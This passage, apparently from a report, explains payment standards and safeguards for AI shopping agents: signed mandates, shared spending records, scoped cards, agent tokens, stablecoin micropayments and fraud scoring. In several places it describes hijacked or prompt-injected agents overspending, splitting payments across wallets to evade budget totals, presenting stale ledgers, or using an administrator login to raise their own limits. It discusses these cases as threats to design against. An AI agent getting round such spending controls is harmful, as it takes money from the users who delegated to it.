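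AP2 treats every agent as a potential attacker and assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, the planting of instructions in text that an agent will read. The checks therefore have to run in ordinary code, and they can catch both mistakes described earlier. A mandate for a lamp can list the product codes of acceptable lamps and a quantity of one. The shop would refuse an order for two lamps because of the quantity, and an order for a toaster because its code is not on the list.

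Either the user's phone or the company that provides her agent signs the mandate, depending on the version of the design. In the first version, the phone holds a credential from an issuer that the shop trusts. EMVCo published a draft for a card credential of this kind in June 2026 (EMVCo, 2026). In the second, the company shows her the mandate in its own app and signs with its own key. AP2's sample open mandates use this second method. It is easier to set up, because the user needs no special credential, but every shop has to decide which agent companies to trust. It is also weaker evidence, because if the agent overspends, the company that provided it is also the one vouching for what she approved.

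### Mastercard's chain of signatures

In March 2026, Mastercard published a similar design that it had developed with Google to work with AP2. The code and specification are open, and Mastercard intends them to work on other payment networks too.

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026) describes up to three layers of signatures. First, a credential provider, which could be the woman's bank, signs a credential containing her email address, the last four digits of her card and her phone's public key. This credential lasts about a year. Her phone then signs the limits and the agent's public key, which gives the agent between 24 hours and 30 days to shop. Finally, the agent signs the finished order, and that signature lasts about five minutes. If she approves the order herself, her phone signs it and the agent's signature is unnecessary.

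Someone checking the $70 basket can work backwards from the agent's signature, which should match the key that the user approved. The user's signature should match the key in the bank's credential, and the bank should have signed that credential. If any signature doesn't match, the basket fails the check.

The agent's final signature has two parts. The card network gets the part with the payment details, and the shop gets the part with the order. Both parts contain the same code, so an investigator could match them later. According to Mobile ID World's *Mastercard and Google Put Passkeys at the Heart of AI Payments*, no single participant sees the full record.

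A technique called selective disclosure also lets the agent hide parts of the limits. Suppose the woman approves six grocers. The mandate contains a hash for each one, and the agent reveals only the name of the grocer it is buying from. That grocer can confirm it is on the list without learning who the other five are. AP2 uses the same technique and allows decoy entries, so a shop can't tell how many others are on the list.

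Mastercard's design lets a computer check the amount and the merchant, but the brand, colour and size the woman asks for serve only as information. If the agent bought the wrong brand of coffee, her description would help to explain the mistake but wouldn't block the purchase. The 30-day maximum is also slightly awkward for monthly shopping, since a mandate she signs on the morning of 1 October expires on the morning of the 31st.

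### The handover to the FIDO Alliance

Google and Mastercard have since contributed both designs to a standards body. The FIDO Alliance (2026) announced on 28 April that its payments working group would review and further develop them. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair that group. A second group is working on how people delegate tasks to agents and how to distinguish the user's actions from the agent's. Its chairs come from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI. OpenAI's role gives AI developers a say they lack in Rain's alliance.

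The working group can still change either design. AP2's mandates changed in name and structure between its first two versions, so companies that build on version 0.2 will probably have to redo some of the work.

In the FIDO Alliance's announcement, Mastercard's chief digital officer, Pablo Fourez, spoke of creating "a shared record of user intent". Signed mandates are shared in the sense that several companies can check the same signatures. For the groceries, the companies also need a common count of what the agent has already spent.

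### How the fourth basket gets through

AP2 does have a budget limit. Whoever checks a payment must add it to everything the agent has already spent under the same *Payment Mandate*, and refuse it if the total is over the budget. The fourth basket would bring the total to $315, so it should fail.

AP2 doesn't make anyone responsible for tracking the total spent. The shops can't do it, because each knows only about its own order. The agent could report its own spending, but AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker. Each shop could sign an entry in a ledger attached to the mandate, but every shop would then see where else the woman buys her food, and a dishonest agent could present an old copy with the latest entries missing.

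The credential provider is in the best position to enforce a spending limit across payments. If all four payments go through one wallet, the wallet company can track the total and refuse to supply a token for the fourth basket. Crossmint, a founding member of the alliance, already offers something close to this. It lets an agent pay several times until the agent has spent a set amount or reached an expiry date.

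This works as long as one company handles every payment. If the woman lets the agent use two cards from two wallets, it might put the first two baskets on one card and the last two on the other. One wallet company would count $165 and the other $150, and neither would see a problem.

| Basket | Total so far | Signed mandate, with nobody keeping a total | Signed mandate with a shared record |
|---|---|---|---|
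| $70 | $70 | Approved | Approved, $230 left |
| $95 | $165 | Approved | Approved, $135 left |
| $90 | $255 | Approved | Approved, $45 left |
| $60 | $315 | Approved | Refused, $15 over |

Without a running total, the fourth basket looks as valid as the first, because all its signatures are genuine and $60 is well below $300. Somebody who later collected all four payment mandates could prove that the agent had overspent, but by then the woman would already have received the food and been billed for it.

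An AP2 mandate for "$300 a month for groceries" needs the "ON_DEMAND" setting. The "MONTHLY" setting requires a month between purchases, so a wallet company that followed it would refuse the second basket. The budget does not reset on the first of the month, so the woman has to approve a new mandate for November. If she gives the agent a list of items, the list has to match a single order, so she can't spread it over four shops.

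AP2 also has a rule to stop an agent from using one mandate for several orders. The agent may not present another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one. Taken literally, this rules out the repeat purchases that the "ON_DEMAND" setting is meant to allow.

AP2 is also unclear about units. It defines the limit on a single payment in cents, but one of its examples is 100.50, which looks like dollars. The example for a total budget is 1000.00. If one developer writes 30000 to mean $300 and another reads it as dollars, the woman's $300 grocery budget becomes $30,000. These are ordinary faults in a draft, and companies would soon find them by testing their systems against one another. The alliance said it would test emerging standards for delegation, and a $300 budget would be a good first test.

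### EMVCo's shared record

On 1 September 2026, EMVCo (2026) published a draft framework aimed at this kind of problem. It focuses on cases where companies have to track a user's permission over time, such as recurring purchases, cumulative budgets and what happens after a sale. Companies involved in a payment would use the proposed "Intent Services" to register, refer to, retrieve and update a mandate.

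For the groceries, the woman's wallet company might register the $300 mandate after she approves it and get a reference number, which each payment request would include. Before approving a basket, the issuer would look up the mandate to see how much of the budget is left. After approving it, the issuer would add the amount to the total. When the request for $60 arrived, the record would show $45 left, so the issuer would decline it.

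EMVCo's framework outlines the roles of the companies involved and the data fields they would need. Some fields register the user's permission, which in the grocery example would include the $300 limit and the expiry date. Others track the permission's current state, such as the $255 already spent, and others control who may retrieve it. The document is a basis for possible specifications, so companies can't yet build a compatible service from it. EMVCo took public comments until 30 September.

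EMVCo presents the service as an addition to signed mandates and names Verifiable Intent as one system it could complement. Clinton Allen, who chairs EMVCo's task force on agent payments, called the service a "common coordination point" in an article for EMVCo. The two fit together well because the signature proves that the woman agreed to $300 and the shared record keeps count of what has been spent.

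EMVCo left two related subjects for possible later publications, Know Your Agent and "Agentic Transaction Indicators", which would mark a payment as made by an agent. The indicators seem more urgent for the grocery purchase, because an issuer that receives an ordinary-looking request for $60 has no reason to look up a mandate unless something in the request shows that an agent is buying. A reference number would show this, but only if every shop and processor passed it on.

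The count also has to be right when two orders arrive together. After the second basket, the woman has $135 left. If the agent sends the $90 and $60 orders at the same moment, two separate checks would approve both, because each is below $135, and the total would still reach $315. Dakota, a digital payments platform with its own form of mandate, warns developers that looking up the remaining budget does not reserve any of it, so another payment can use the money first. A shared record therefore needs to hold the amount while the issuer decides, much as an issuer sets aside credit when it approves a card payment.

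Refunds can also change whether a purchase fits the limit. Suppose the second shop was out of several items and refunded $20 of the $95. The woman would then have spent $235 on the first three baskets, and the fourth, at $60, would bring her to $295, which is within her limit. AP2's budget rule covers adding payments but not subtracting refunds, so a company that followed it exactly would still refuse the fourth basket. EMVCo's interest in what happens after a sale is encouraging, because grocers often refund missing items and a count that ignored those refunds would soon annoy people.

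### Vague instructions

The woman may or may not count wine, a frying pan or a gift card as groceries, but a shop's computer needs a rule. AP2 version 0.2 cannot limit purchases by category. She can approve either a list of product codes, which could run to hundreds for a month's food, or a list of grocers. If she approves a list of grocers, the agent can spend $60 on wine and pass every check.

Her instructions for the lamp raise a similar problem, because she wanted it by Friday. AP2 can limit the payment date but has no standard limit for the delivery date. Developers can create new limits, but a shop that doesn't recognize one has to reject the mandate. *Verifiable Intent* (Borthwick and Msebenzi, 2026), a proposed extension to Mastercard's design, describes the same rule in that design. It proposes adding conditions about the outside world, such as whether the wallet still has enough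 money.

Rejecting unknown limits is the safe choice, since a shop that ignored one might sell the agent something the woman had ruled out. But a more precise mandate will work at fewer shops, at least until the others update their software. A common rule should start with a short list of limits that every shop has to support. I would put delivery dates and broad categories of goods near the top.

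The agent also drafts the mandate. If it has misunderstood the woman, the mistake goes into the document she signs unless she spots it. She has a fair chance of doing so if the mandate says "up to $300 in October, at these six shops", but few people will read two hundred product codes before approving with a thumbprint. Companies could test this cheaply by showing sample mandates to ordinary users and asking what the agent may buy. If many of them get it wrong, their signatures are very weak evidence of what they wanted.

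When a shop can't tell whether an order fits the mandate, AP2 lets it return an error and ask for the user's direct approval. This is sensible for an unusual order, but if every order needs approval, the agent saves the user little work.

### When she changes her mind

Suppose that on 15 October, after two baskets, the woman decides to go away for the rest of the month and tells the agent to stop. If someone has hijacked the agent, it can keep buying, because it still holds a valid mandate with $135 left and the third shop has no way of knowing that she has withdrawn it.

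AP2's main protection is a short lifespan for each mandate. It recommends the earliest expiry that still lets the agent finish the task, and its sample mandates last one hour. That is long enough to buy a pair of shoes, but a mandate for a monthly budget has to last a month. AP2 also recommends that the agent's software let users manage their active mandates, which means the woman would cancel a mandate through the same software she may be trying to stop. She could instead ask her wallet company to stop supplying tokens, or cancel the card, though cancelling the card would also stop her own purchases with it.

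A shared record handles this better because she can mark the mandate as withdrawn, and the next issuer to look it up declines the payment. The companies still need to agree on when a withdrawal takes effect, because the third shop may already have packed the $90 basket. A simple rule would stop any payment the issuer has not yet approved and leave approved ones to the shop's usual cancellation policy.

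Changing the limit can also cause problems. Users of Dakota's platform once had to cancel a mandate and create a new one to do this, which gave the agent a full new budget. If the woman did this on 15 October to raise her limit to $350, the agent could spend $350 on top of the $165 it had already spent. Dakota now lets users amend a mandate without resetting the amount spent, which would leave the agent $185.

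### What the shared record reveals

Signed mandates can keep each shop from learning about the others, but a shared record collects the purchases in one place. If the woman uses a single card, its issuer already knows where she shops and how much she spends. The operator of a shared record could also learn about purchases on her other cards and the instructions she gave her agent. Revealing those instructions is harmless if she asked for groceries, but much less so if she asked for medicine.

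To enforce the $300 limit, the operator needs only a reference number, the limit, the total spent so far, the expiry date and a record of whether she has withdrawn the mandate. The list of goods can stay in the signed mandate, where the shop checks it.

The operator should also limit what its replies reveal. If it told the fourth shop that $45 was left, the shop would learn that she had spent $255 elsewhere, and could offer her agent a basket for exactly $45. A yes or no reveals less, but a shop that could ask repeatedly about different amounts would soon work out the balance. It therefore makes sense to let only the issuer ask, and only about a real payment.

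### Who runs it

If the shared record's operator has an outage, issuers can either decline every agent's payment, which will leave some people without their shopping, or approve payments without checking, which will let some agents overspend. Approving the woman's fourth basket unchecked would cost her at most $15, but for a company whose agent orders $300,000 of parts, declining is probably wiser. A common rule could let issuers approve small payments during an outage and add them to the count afterwards.

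EMVCo's announcement did not name an operator. If Visa and Mastercard each ran a service for their own cards, the agent could again put $165 on one card and $150 on the other, and both services would approve. The services would have to exchange totals, or the woman would have to register her mandate with a single service that covered both cards. EMVCo's framework also covers only cards. If the agent sent stablecoins directly from a wallet, that payment would not be counted unless the wallet company chose to report it. Several of the alliance's members work on such payments, so they have good reason to raise the problem.

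A woman with one card has a simpler option. Her issuer already sees every payment on that card, so it could give the agent a separate card with a $300 monthly limit. It could then decline the fourth basket without consulting anyone, stopping the agent at $255, though it still couldn't tell whether the agent had bought groceries or a toaster.

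## Giving the agent a limited means of payment

A user can give an agent a separate card with its own limit, like the $300 grocery card. She could also give it her own card number, a payment token tied to the agent, or a wallet of stablecoins.

A cardholder can most easily let an agent pay by giving it her own card number, but this is the worst option. The agent has to enter the number, expiry date and security code at each checkout, so it has to store them, and copies can end up in the records of the company that runs the agent. Anyone who finds them can spend up to her full credit limit. Her issuer can't easily separate the agent's purchases from her own, because both use the same number.

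Several companies give the agent a virtual card, which is a working card number with no physical card. The trading app Robinhood links one to the customer's account, and the customer can delete the card at any time, according to Fortune (2026). Customers can also cap the agent's monthly spending and ask for an alert when it makes a large purchase. For businesses, Ramp's *Agent Cards* describes a more restricted card number that works once, at one merchant, up to the amount the agent requested. Mercury, Corpay and Sunrate also give agents company cards, according to PYMNTS's *FinTechs Hand AI Agents the Company Card* (2026).

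Stripe's wallet for agents requires the user to approve each purchase. The agent requests the money and explains what it is for, and once the user approves in Stripe's app or on the web, the agent gets a one-time card or a token (Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay*). Rain cites an Accenture survey of more than 25,000 consumers in which 32 per cent were comfortable delegating a purchase decision if they kept the final approval, but only 9 per cent were open to letting an agent shop and pay alone. Rain's products are mostly for purchases that agents make alone, where limits have to take the place of the user's approval.

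### Scoped cards and the Agent Control Layer

Rain sells its cards through other companies, which it calls partners. The woman would find a scoped card inside a shopping or banking app and would probably never hear of Rain.

Somebody has to choose the card's limits before Rain issues it. Rain's *A closer look at scoped cards* lists these limits as a maximum amount, approved merchants or types of merchant, and an expiry date. The card can close after one purchase, stay open until the agent has spent a fixed budget, or refill on a schedule. Rain also requires the cardholder to pass an identity check, as it does for all its cards, so each card is linked to a known person or business.

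On 9 June 2026, Rain released a beta of the Agent Control Layer, the software that lets partners and their users set these limits (Rain, 2026). By then, Rain's customers had been using scoped cards for agents for months. One customer, the start-up Sponge, issues cards that draw on its users' stablecoins.

The Agent Control Layer has limits for each user's agent and for the partner's whole card programme. The user's limits cover amounts, merchants, how often the agent may spend and when the card expires. The partner can cap the number of active cards and total spending by all its users' agents.

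Programme limits matter when many agents make the same mistake at once. Suppose an app has 10,000 users, each with a $120 card for an agent. If a faulty update makes every agent buy a useless $120 gadget, each purchase is within its card's limit, but the users could lose $1.2 million in total. A programme cap of $200,000 would stop the agents after about 1,700 purchases. The cap could also block legitimate orders on the busiest shopping day of the year, so the partner has to monitor spending against it and have somebody available to raise it.

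The controls also cover bank and stablecoin transfers. A business can restrict its agent to approved suppliers, a fixed schedule and a set amount. According to Rain's *Introducing the Agent Control Layer*, only a human administrator can change those terms. If a supplier bills $5,200 and the limit is $5,000, the agent can't raise the limit and pay.

A spending limit works only if the agent has no access to the administrator's login. Many agents work inside a person's browser, where they may already be signed in as the administrator. Asking for a fingerprint before any increase in the limit would fix most of the problem, and a common rule could require this for every kind of agent payment.

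### A $120 card and four purchases

Suppose the woman asks her agent to buy size 8 running shoes. At noon on Monday, her shopping app gets the agent a scoped card that has a $120 limit, works only at shoe shops and expires after 24 hours. Here are four purchases the agent might try.

| Attempted purchase | When | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $135 running shoes, size 8, from a shoe shop | Monday, 1 pm | Declined, over $120 |
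| $60 headphones from an electronics shop | Monday, 2 pm | Declined, wrong type of merchant |
| $95 running shoes, size 8, from a shoe shop | Tuesday, 3 pm | Declined, card expired |
| $95 running shoes, size 5, from a shoe shop | Monday, 3 pm | Approved |

The size 5 shoes pass every limit, even though she can't wear them. If the agent had ordered size 8 from the same shop for the same price, Rain would have received the same request, because an ordinary card request gives the shop and the amount but not the size. Tighter limits wouldn't help, since even a card that allowed exactly $95 at that one shop for one hour would still pay for the wrong shoes. Catching the mistake requires comparing the order with a mandate.

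The third purchase shows the opposite problem, because the card stopped her from getting shoes she wanted. Less obvious mismatches can also block a purchase. The acquirer gives each merchant a code for its main line of business, so a department store that sells the right shoes doesn't count as a shoe shop. A $115 pair with $8 delivery costs $123, which is over the limit. Some shops ask for approval again when they send the goods, and if one did so on Wednesday, the card would have expired the day before.

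People who have a few good purchases blocked will set looser limits next time, which makes the card less useful as a safeguard. A partner will miss this if it counts only the bad purchases its cards have blocked, so it should also count the good ones.

### How stablecoins back the card

Stablecoins can fund a scoped card. Users of Rain's stablecoin cards originally had to move coins into a collateral contract before they could spend anything, and top it up when it ran low, so they had to watch both that balance and the one in their wallet. In Rain's newer method, called real-time funding, the coins stay in the wallet until there is a purchase, as they did for the lamp. The user approves a maximum amount that the card can draw and can revoke that approval at any time.

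Suppose the woman has 300 USDC in her wallet and has approved 200 for the card. The agent finds the right shoes for $95. In outline, this happens:

1. The shop's request reaches Rain through the acquirer and Visa.
2. Rain checks the amount, the type of merchant and the expiry date against the card's limits.
3. Rain checks that the wallet holds at least 95 USDC and that she has approved that much.
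4. The wallet sends 95 USDC to the collateral contract, which leaves her with 205, and Rain approves the purchase.
5. Settlement follows as it did for the lamp, with Rain paying Visa and then repaying itself from the contract.

Rain is in effect lending her $95 for a short time, with her coins as security. The loan can last longer on Rain's own corporate card, which lets companies carry a balance until the 8th of the month. Rain then takes whatever they still owe from their collateral. Rain itself borrows the money for each purchase from a lender, according to Keyrock's *Stablecoin Payments*.

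According to Weiss (2026), Rain already settles with Visa in stablecoins, but in May 2026 it was still exploring how to do the same with Mastercard. Plasma's *How Stablecoin Card Issuance Works* explains that the usual card fees and chargeback rules apply either way. The woman can therefore pay with stablecoins and still dispute the purchase.

The amount she approved is also a second limit. If somebody at the app sets the card's limit to $1,200 by mistake, the card still can't draw more than 200 USDC from her wallet. But the second limit can also block a purchase she wants. If she has approved only 50 USDC, a card with a $120 limit will decline the shoe purchase, however much USDC she owns.

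### Agent Vaults

A scoped card lets an agent spend money but not hold it. Rain's Agent Vaults give the agent an account, which another company offers in its own app under its own brand. Users can fund the vault by bank transfer, card or stablecoin, and the agent can also receive payments from people, businesses and other agents.

The app's developer chooses whether the vault holds stablecoins in a wallet or ordinary money in a bank account. The cash goes to banks with federal deposit insurance, according to Sacra's *Rain*, although Rain has not named them. This insurance covers bank failures but not an agent's mistaken purchases.

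An agent can spend from the vault with scoped Visa or Mastercard cards, send bank payments to more than 80 countries, or transfer stablecoins. The Agent Control Layer sets the limits for all three. Two of the alliance's founding members are involved: Turnkey secures the wallets, and Basis Theory handles the card tokens.

Much of Rain's pitch is about who earns the fees. If an app uses another firm's wallet, that firm may put its name on the user's statement and keep the revenue. Agent Vaults lets the app's developer keep its own brand on the statement and earn interchange on card purchases, plus any fees it adds to transfers. This is a reasonable offer to a small company that needs income, but it also means the company running the agent can earn more when the agent spends more or pays by card. Users should know this, and a common rule could require developers to tell them.

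So far, agents spend little through Rain. Farooq Malik, Rain's chief executive, said in November that they were spending millions of dollars a month on things like travel and reservations, according to Sacra. If the total were $5 million a month, agents would account for about 2 per cent of the spending on Rain's cards.

### Agent tokens from Visa and Mastercard

An agent token is a payment token that the card network creates for one agent from a card the woman already has. Her bank still decides whether to approve each payment, and the purchase appears on her usual statement and uses her usual credit.

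Visa offers these tokens through Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard through Agent Pay. In June 2026 Visa agreed to put its system into OpenAI's models so that agents using them could pay with tokens, according to American Banker's *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?*. In November the Japanese phone company Rakuten Mobile announced that it was connecting Agent Pay to its service for downloadable travel phone plans (PYMNTS's *Rakuten Teams With Mastercard to Power Agentic Commerce*, 2026).

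Smaller firms can build on the tokens too. Crossmint lets eligible Visa cardholders in the United States give an agent a token with spending controls. Basis Theory stores the real card number where the agent can't reach it, according to LeoDex's *Crossmint Launches Visa Card Payments API for AI Agents*.

A scoped card is a new card with its own number and limits, while an agent token is a restricted way of using an existing card. The difference affects how quickly each can spread. Rain is an issuer, so it can create a scoped card by itself, and the agent can use it at any online shop that takes Visa. A token needs more companies to cooperate, because the network has to accept the agent and the woman's bank has to accept the token.

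Scoped cards and tokens tied to one agent also protect against different things. A thief who copies the number of a $120 scoped card can spend whatever is left of the $120. A token tied to one agent should be useless to anyone else, whatever the cardholder's credit limit. But if someone hijacks the agent itself, the cardholder is protected only by whatever spending cap came with the token. A careful app would use both protections, and Agent Vaults can work this way because Rain designed them to support both networks' programmes.

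In June 2026 Visa said it would also add details to tokens about the type of transaction, where the token is being used and who is paying, along with a signal of how far to trust the payment (PYMNTS's *Visa Launches AI and Stablecoin Tools to Power Agentic Commerce* (2026)). The issuer of a scoped card has less need for this information because it created the card for an agent.

Banks have a commercial reason to prefer tokens. The woman's bank earns the interchange if her agent buys the $95 shoes with a token, but not if the agent uses a card from Rain or Robinhood. But Richard Crone, a payments consultant, complained to American Banker that Visa was equipping AI companies before its own banks and retailers, which could leave customers dealing with ChatGPT and rarely opening their bank's app.

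### Paying for one web page

Cards work well for buying shoes but badly for very small purchases. Before choosing a pair, the agent might try to read a test of running shoes that a website sells for five cents. Opening an account there would be too much trouble for one article, and the site's owner wouldn't want to pay card fees on such a small sale.

Although Rain sells cards, its head of product, Shah, argues in *Machine-initiated payments will unlock new opportunities for payment credentials* that cards were not designed for software buying from software, though Shah expects scoped cards to remain useful at ordinary shops. A card number identifies an account, and Shah wants a credential that also specifies what the user has allowed, who is paying and how to cancel the permission.

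Coinbase and Cloudflare back a method called x402 for payments like the five-cent page. The name comes from "402 Payment Required", a reply that the designers of the web set aside for payments in the 1990s and that hardly anyone then used. The agent needs a wallet with some USDC in it, and the purchase goes like this:

1. **Request.** The agent asks the website for the page.
2. **Price.** The site sends back a 402 reply with the price, the stablecoin and blockchain it accepts, and the address to pay.
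3. **Signed payment.** The agent's wallet signs an authorization to move 0.05 USDC to that address. The agent asks for the page again and attaches the signature.
4. **Settlement.** The site passes the signature to a facilitator, a service that checks it and submits the transfer to the blockchain.
5. **Delivery.** The site sends the page.

The signature covers the amount, the recipient, a time limit and a nonce, so the facilitator can't raise the price, send the money somewhere else or collect it twice. *Payment rails*, a developer's guide to an agent wallet, explains that the facilitator also pays the blockchain's fee, known as gas, so the wallet needs no other currency. The exchange can finish in seconds.

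The weak point is that payment and delivery don't happen at the same time. If the site takes the five cents and then sends an error message, no issuer or card network can reverse the payment. If the site sends the page before the transfer goes through, it risks not being paid, because the agent may have emptied its wallet in the meantime. Few people will mind losing five cents, but it is harder to decide who should bear the loss on a larger payment.

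Small payments can also add up without anyone noticing. Fireblocks expects agents to make thousands of calls an hour to paid services and argues that cards and subscriptions hinder them. It sells technology for holding digital assets, so it would benefit if agents paid with those instead. If agents do make that many calls, one that mistakenly buys the same five-cent page 1,000 times an hour will spend $1,200 in a day without any single payment looking suspicious.

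The obvious remedy is to give the agent a budget. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has a preview service that gives an agent a stablecoin budget and a time limit for each session, according to AWS's *Enable safe agentic payments with built-in guardrails using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments*. With a budget of $2 for an hour, the confused agent would have to stop after 40 pages. The limit has to be enforced by the wallet company or the wallet's own code. If the agent holds the wallet's private key and can sign any transaction, it can spend the whole balance, so the user should put in no more than she can afford to lose.

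### What a five-cent payment costs

Card processors usually charge the seller a percentage of the payment plus a fixed amount. Stripe's standard price for an online payment with a US card is 2.9 per cent plus 30 cents. Coinbase, which runs a facilitator for x402, charges the seller a tenth of a cent for each payment after the first 1,000 in a month.

| Purchase | Fee by card | Fee by stablecoin |
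|---|---|---|
| One page for $0.05 | 30.1 cents | 0.1 cent |
| $10 of credit with the website | 59 cents | 0.1 cent |
| Shoes for $95 | $3.06 | 0.1 cent |

By card, the website would lose about 25 cents on each page it sold. By stablecoin, it keeps 4.9 cents out of five.

Cards look more practical if the agent buys many pages from one website. It could pay $10 in advance for 200 pages, and the 59-cent fee would come to about 0.3 cents a page. That is still three times the stablecoin fee, but a website could accept it. Paying in advance makes no sense if the agent wants one page from each of 200 websites. The case for stablecoins is strongest for this kind of buying, which is probably how a research agent would shop.

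The table makes stablecoins look slightly better than they are, because the woman may have to pay to turn her dollars into USDC, and the website may have to pay to turn the USDC back into dollars. A tenth of a cent is also too much for the smallest payments. Circle's Nanopayments go down to a millionth of a dollar, according to Beluga. Payments that small make sense only if somebody adds up many of them before settling the total on a blockchain.

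The stablecoin would save the shop about $3 on the shoes. The woman would give up her right to a chargeback, and probably her card rewards. She has no reason to accept that unless the shop shares the saving with her, and even with $3 off she might prefer being able to get her $95 back.

### Mastercard's Agent Pay for Machines

Mastercard (2026) launched Agent Pay for Machines on 10 June, the day after Rain released its Agent Control Layer. The older Agent Pay sets out how trusted agents take part in payments, such as a purchase from a shop. Agent Pay for Machines is for software that makes frequent, fast purchases from other software, sometimes for a fraction of a cent.

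Mastercard gives the example of a woman opening a flower shop who asks an agent to build her website within a budget. The agent buys a domain name, hosting, images and checkout pages from different companies. Mastercard would provide credentials for the agent, spending limits that computers enforce, connections to the sellers, and settlement by card, bank account or stablecoin. The credentials can use Verifiable Intent, Mastercard's system of signed mandates.

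More than 30 companies signed up as first participants and supporters, including Rain and six other founding members of the alliance: Basis Theory, Coinflow, Crossmint, PayOS, the Solana Foundation and Turnkey. Coinbase's statement of support mentioned open standards like x402, so Mastercard may end up carrying x402 payments instead of competing with them.

Mastercard published no prices with the launch, and did not explain how it would make payments of less than a cent worthwhile. Given the fees above, it will probably have to bundle them or settle them in stablecoins. It did promise guaranteed settlement, so sellers can deliver at once without worrying about an empty wallet. The flower shop's owner might care more about getting her money back if the images turn out to be stolen. One of the supporters, t54 Labs, offers to collect evidence for such disputes, but Mastercard did not say what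 rules would decide them.

Visa has its own wallet for agents, Visa CLI, and released a new version in November (PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026)).

### Which one to use

| | Own card number | Restricted card | Agent token | Stablecoin wallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where it works | Any online shop that takes the card | Any online shop within the limits | Card shops, if the bank and the agent take part | Sellers that accept the coin |
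| Most a hijacked agent can spend | Her full credit limit | What is left on the card | The cap on the token, or her credit limit if it has none | What is left in the budget or wallet |
| When the seller gets the money | Usually in days | Usually in days | Usually in days | In seconds |
| Five-cent purchases | Too expensive | Too expensive | Too expensive | Practical |
| Getting the money back | Chargeback | Chargeback | Chargeback | Only if the seller agrees |

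The strongest argument for cards is that merchants already accept them. Rain's scoped cards work at more than 175 million merchant locations without any changes on the merchant's side. An agent with only stablecoins can buy only from shops that accept them.

For most people, an agent token with a spending cap looks like the best choice for ordinary shopping, once banks support it widely. Until then, a restricted card does nearly the same job and is already available. It also suits people who want to keep the agent's spending separate from their own. A stablecoin wallet makes sense for tiny purchases from many sellers and for payments between businesses that already trust each other, but it is a poor choice for expensive purchases from unfamiliar sellers.

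### Why the rules have to fit both

The flower shop's owner gives her agent one budget for the website, whichever payment technology it uses. The shared count proposed for mandates therefore has to include stablecoin payments as well as card payments.

Even if the card issuer and the wallet company share a count, they have to agree on what her limits mean. She can restrict a card to web-hosting companies because acquirers give each merchant a category code. A blockchain address has no such code, so the wallet company would need an up-to-date list of approved addresses. If she cancels the card to stop the agent, the issuer refuses the next request, but a seller may still be able to collect a stablecoin payment the agent has already signed until the signature expires.

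Rules written for only one system could seriously damage the other. Requiring a card-style dispute procedure for every payment would make it impossible to sell a page for five cents, and requiring a blockchain wallet signature for every payment would prevent the agent from buying shoes from most shops. If only stablecoins had lighter rules, developers could route large purchases through them to avoid the stricter checks, and their users would lose the right to a chargeback without realizing it. It would be better to base the rules on the size and kind of purchase than on the technology.

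The alliance is unusually well placed to work this out because its members include both card and stablecoin companies. It could start with a small test in which an agent gets a scoped card, a stablecoin wallet and a single $20 budget for the day, covering both. The agent would spend $12 by card and $8 in stablecoins, then try to buy one more five-cent page. The wallet should refuse the payment. The testers would then raise the budget to $30, have the owner press one stop button, and time how long it takes before both the card and the wallet refuse to pay.

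## Catching fraud when the buyer is software

A spending limit caps the loss from a bad purchase, but during authorization the issuer still has to decide within a second or two whether to approve the payment.

It makes this decision with a score. Software that has learned from past payments, including many fraudulent ones, estimates how closely a new payment resembles the fraudulent ones. *Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity* (2026) lists the usual inputs as the amount, the time, how often the customer buys, the merchant and the customer's history. On a scale of 0 to 100, the woman's $80 lamp, ordered from her phone on a weekday evening, might score 5. A $900 television ordered at 3 am from a device she has never used might score 85. The issuer approves payments with low scores and declines those with high scores. For scores in between, it can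 ask for more proof, such as a one-time code.

Plenty of honest people shop at 3 am or buy a new phone, so the issuer suspects fraud only when a purchase looks odd in several ways at once, as every purchase by an agent does.

| Signal | When an agent buys | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Device | A server that other people's agents also use | The agent's key or payment token |
| Typing and touch | Missing, or produced by software | How the user behaved when she set up the agent |
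| Location | A data centre, perhaps abroad | The data centres its operator normally uses |
| Time of day | Any hour | The start and expiry of the mandate |
| Buying habits | Her tastes, but often unfamiliar shops | The goods, shops and budget in the mandate |

The replacements help only if something in the payment request shows the issuer that an agent is buying.

An issuer could also learn each agent's habits, as it does with cardholders. If an agent usually compares six shops before paying, a purchase from an unknown seller after ten seconds should raise its fraud score. But an agent's habits can also change overnight when its model is updated. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues compared a preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model with the official release. The preview favoured products in the bottom row of a shop's page, while the release favoured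 those in the top row. An update like that could send thousands of agents to different products on the same day, with no fraud involved. A common rule could require operators to warn issuers before they change models, which would take very little effort.

### Visa's purchase of BioCatch

On 3 August 2026, about two weeks before Rain announced the alliance, Visa (2026) agreed to pay $2.4 billion in cash for BioCatch, a company that detects fraud from how people behave. Visa completed the purchase on 1 December, some months earlier than it had expected.

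Banks put BioCatch's code in their websites and apps to record how customers type, swipe, move the mouse and hold their phones. The code also detects hesitation, according to Forrester's *Visa To Acquire Behavioral Biometrics Specialist BioCatch For $2.4 Billion*. A thief who has a customer's password will probably not type like that customer. More than 400 financial institutions use the service, which analyses 20 billion sessions a month, according to FinWave Japan's *Visa、12月1日にBioCatchの買収完了、行動起点の不正検知を決済サービスへ統合* (2026). Mastercard bought a similar company, NuData, almost a decade earlier, according to Biometric Update's *Visa acquires behavioral biometrics pioneer BioCatch amid fraud prevention build-up*.

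The high price paid for BioCatch's data on how people handle their phones is less strange than it may look, because BioCatch mainly watches people using their bank, and they will still do that when agents do the shopping. A customer may open her bank's app to connect an agent, approve a mandate or raise a limit. A criminal who takes over her account would have to do the same things, and so would a victim following a scammer's instructions over the phone. BioCatch's software looks for signs that the user is a stranger or is being coerced. It also checks whether an AI agent is operating the session.

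American Banker presented the deal as a response to how hard it is to tell good bots from bad ones. Visa's own reasons were broader: account takeovers, scams, fraudulent applications and accounts that criminals use to move money. BioCatch should help with agents when a user delegates a task to them, but it will give an issuer much less information about a payment that an agent makes from a data centre hours later.

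### Four kinds of bad purchase

Suppose the woman finds a $95 charge for shoes she doesn't want. Four quite different things could have happened.

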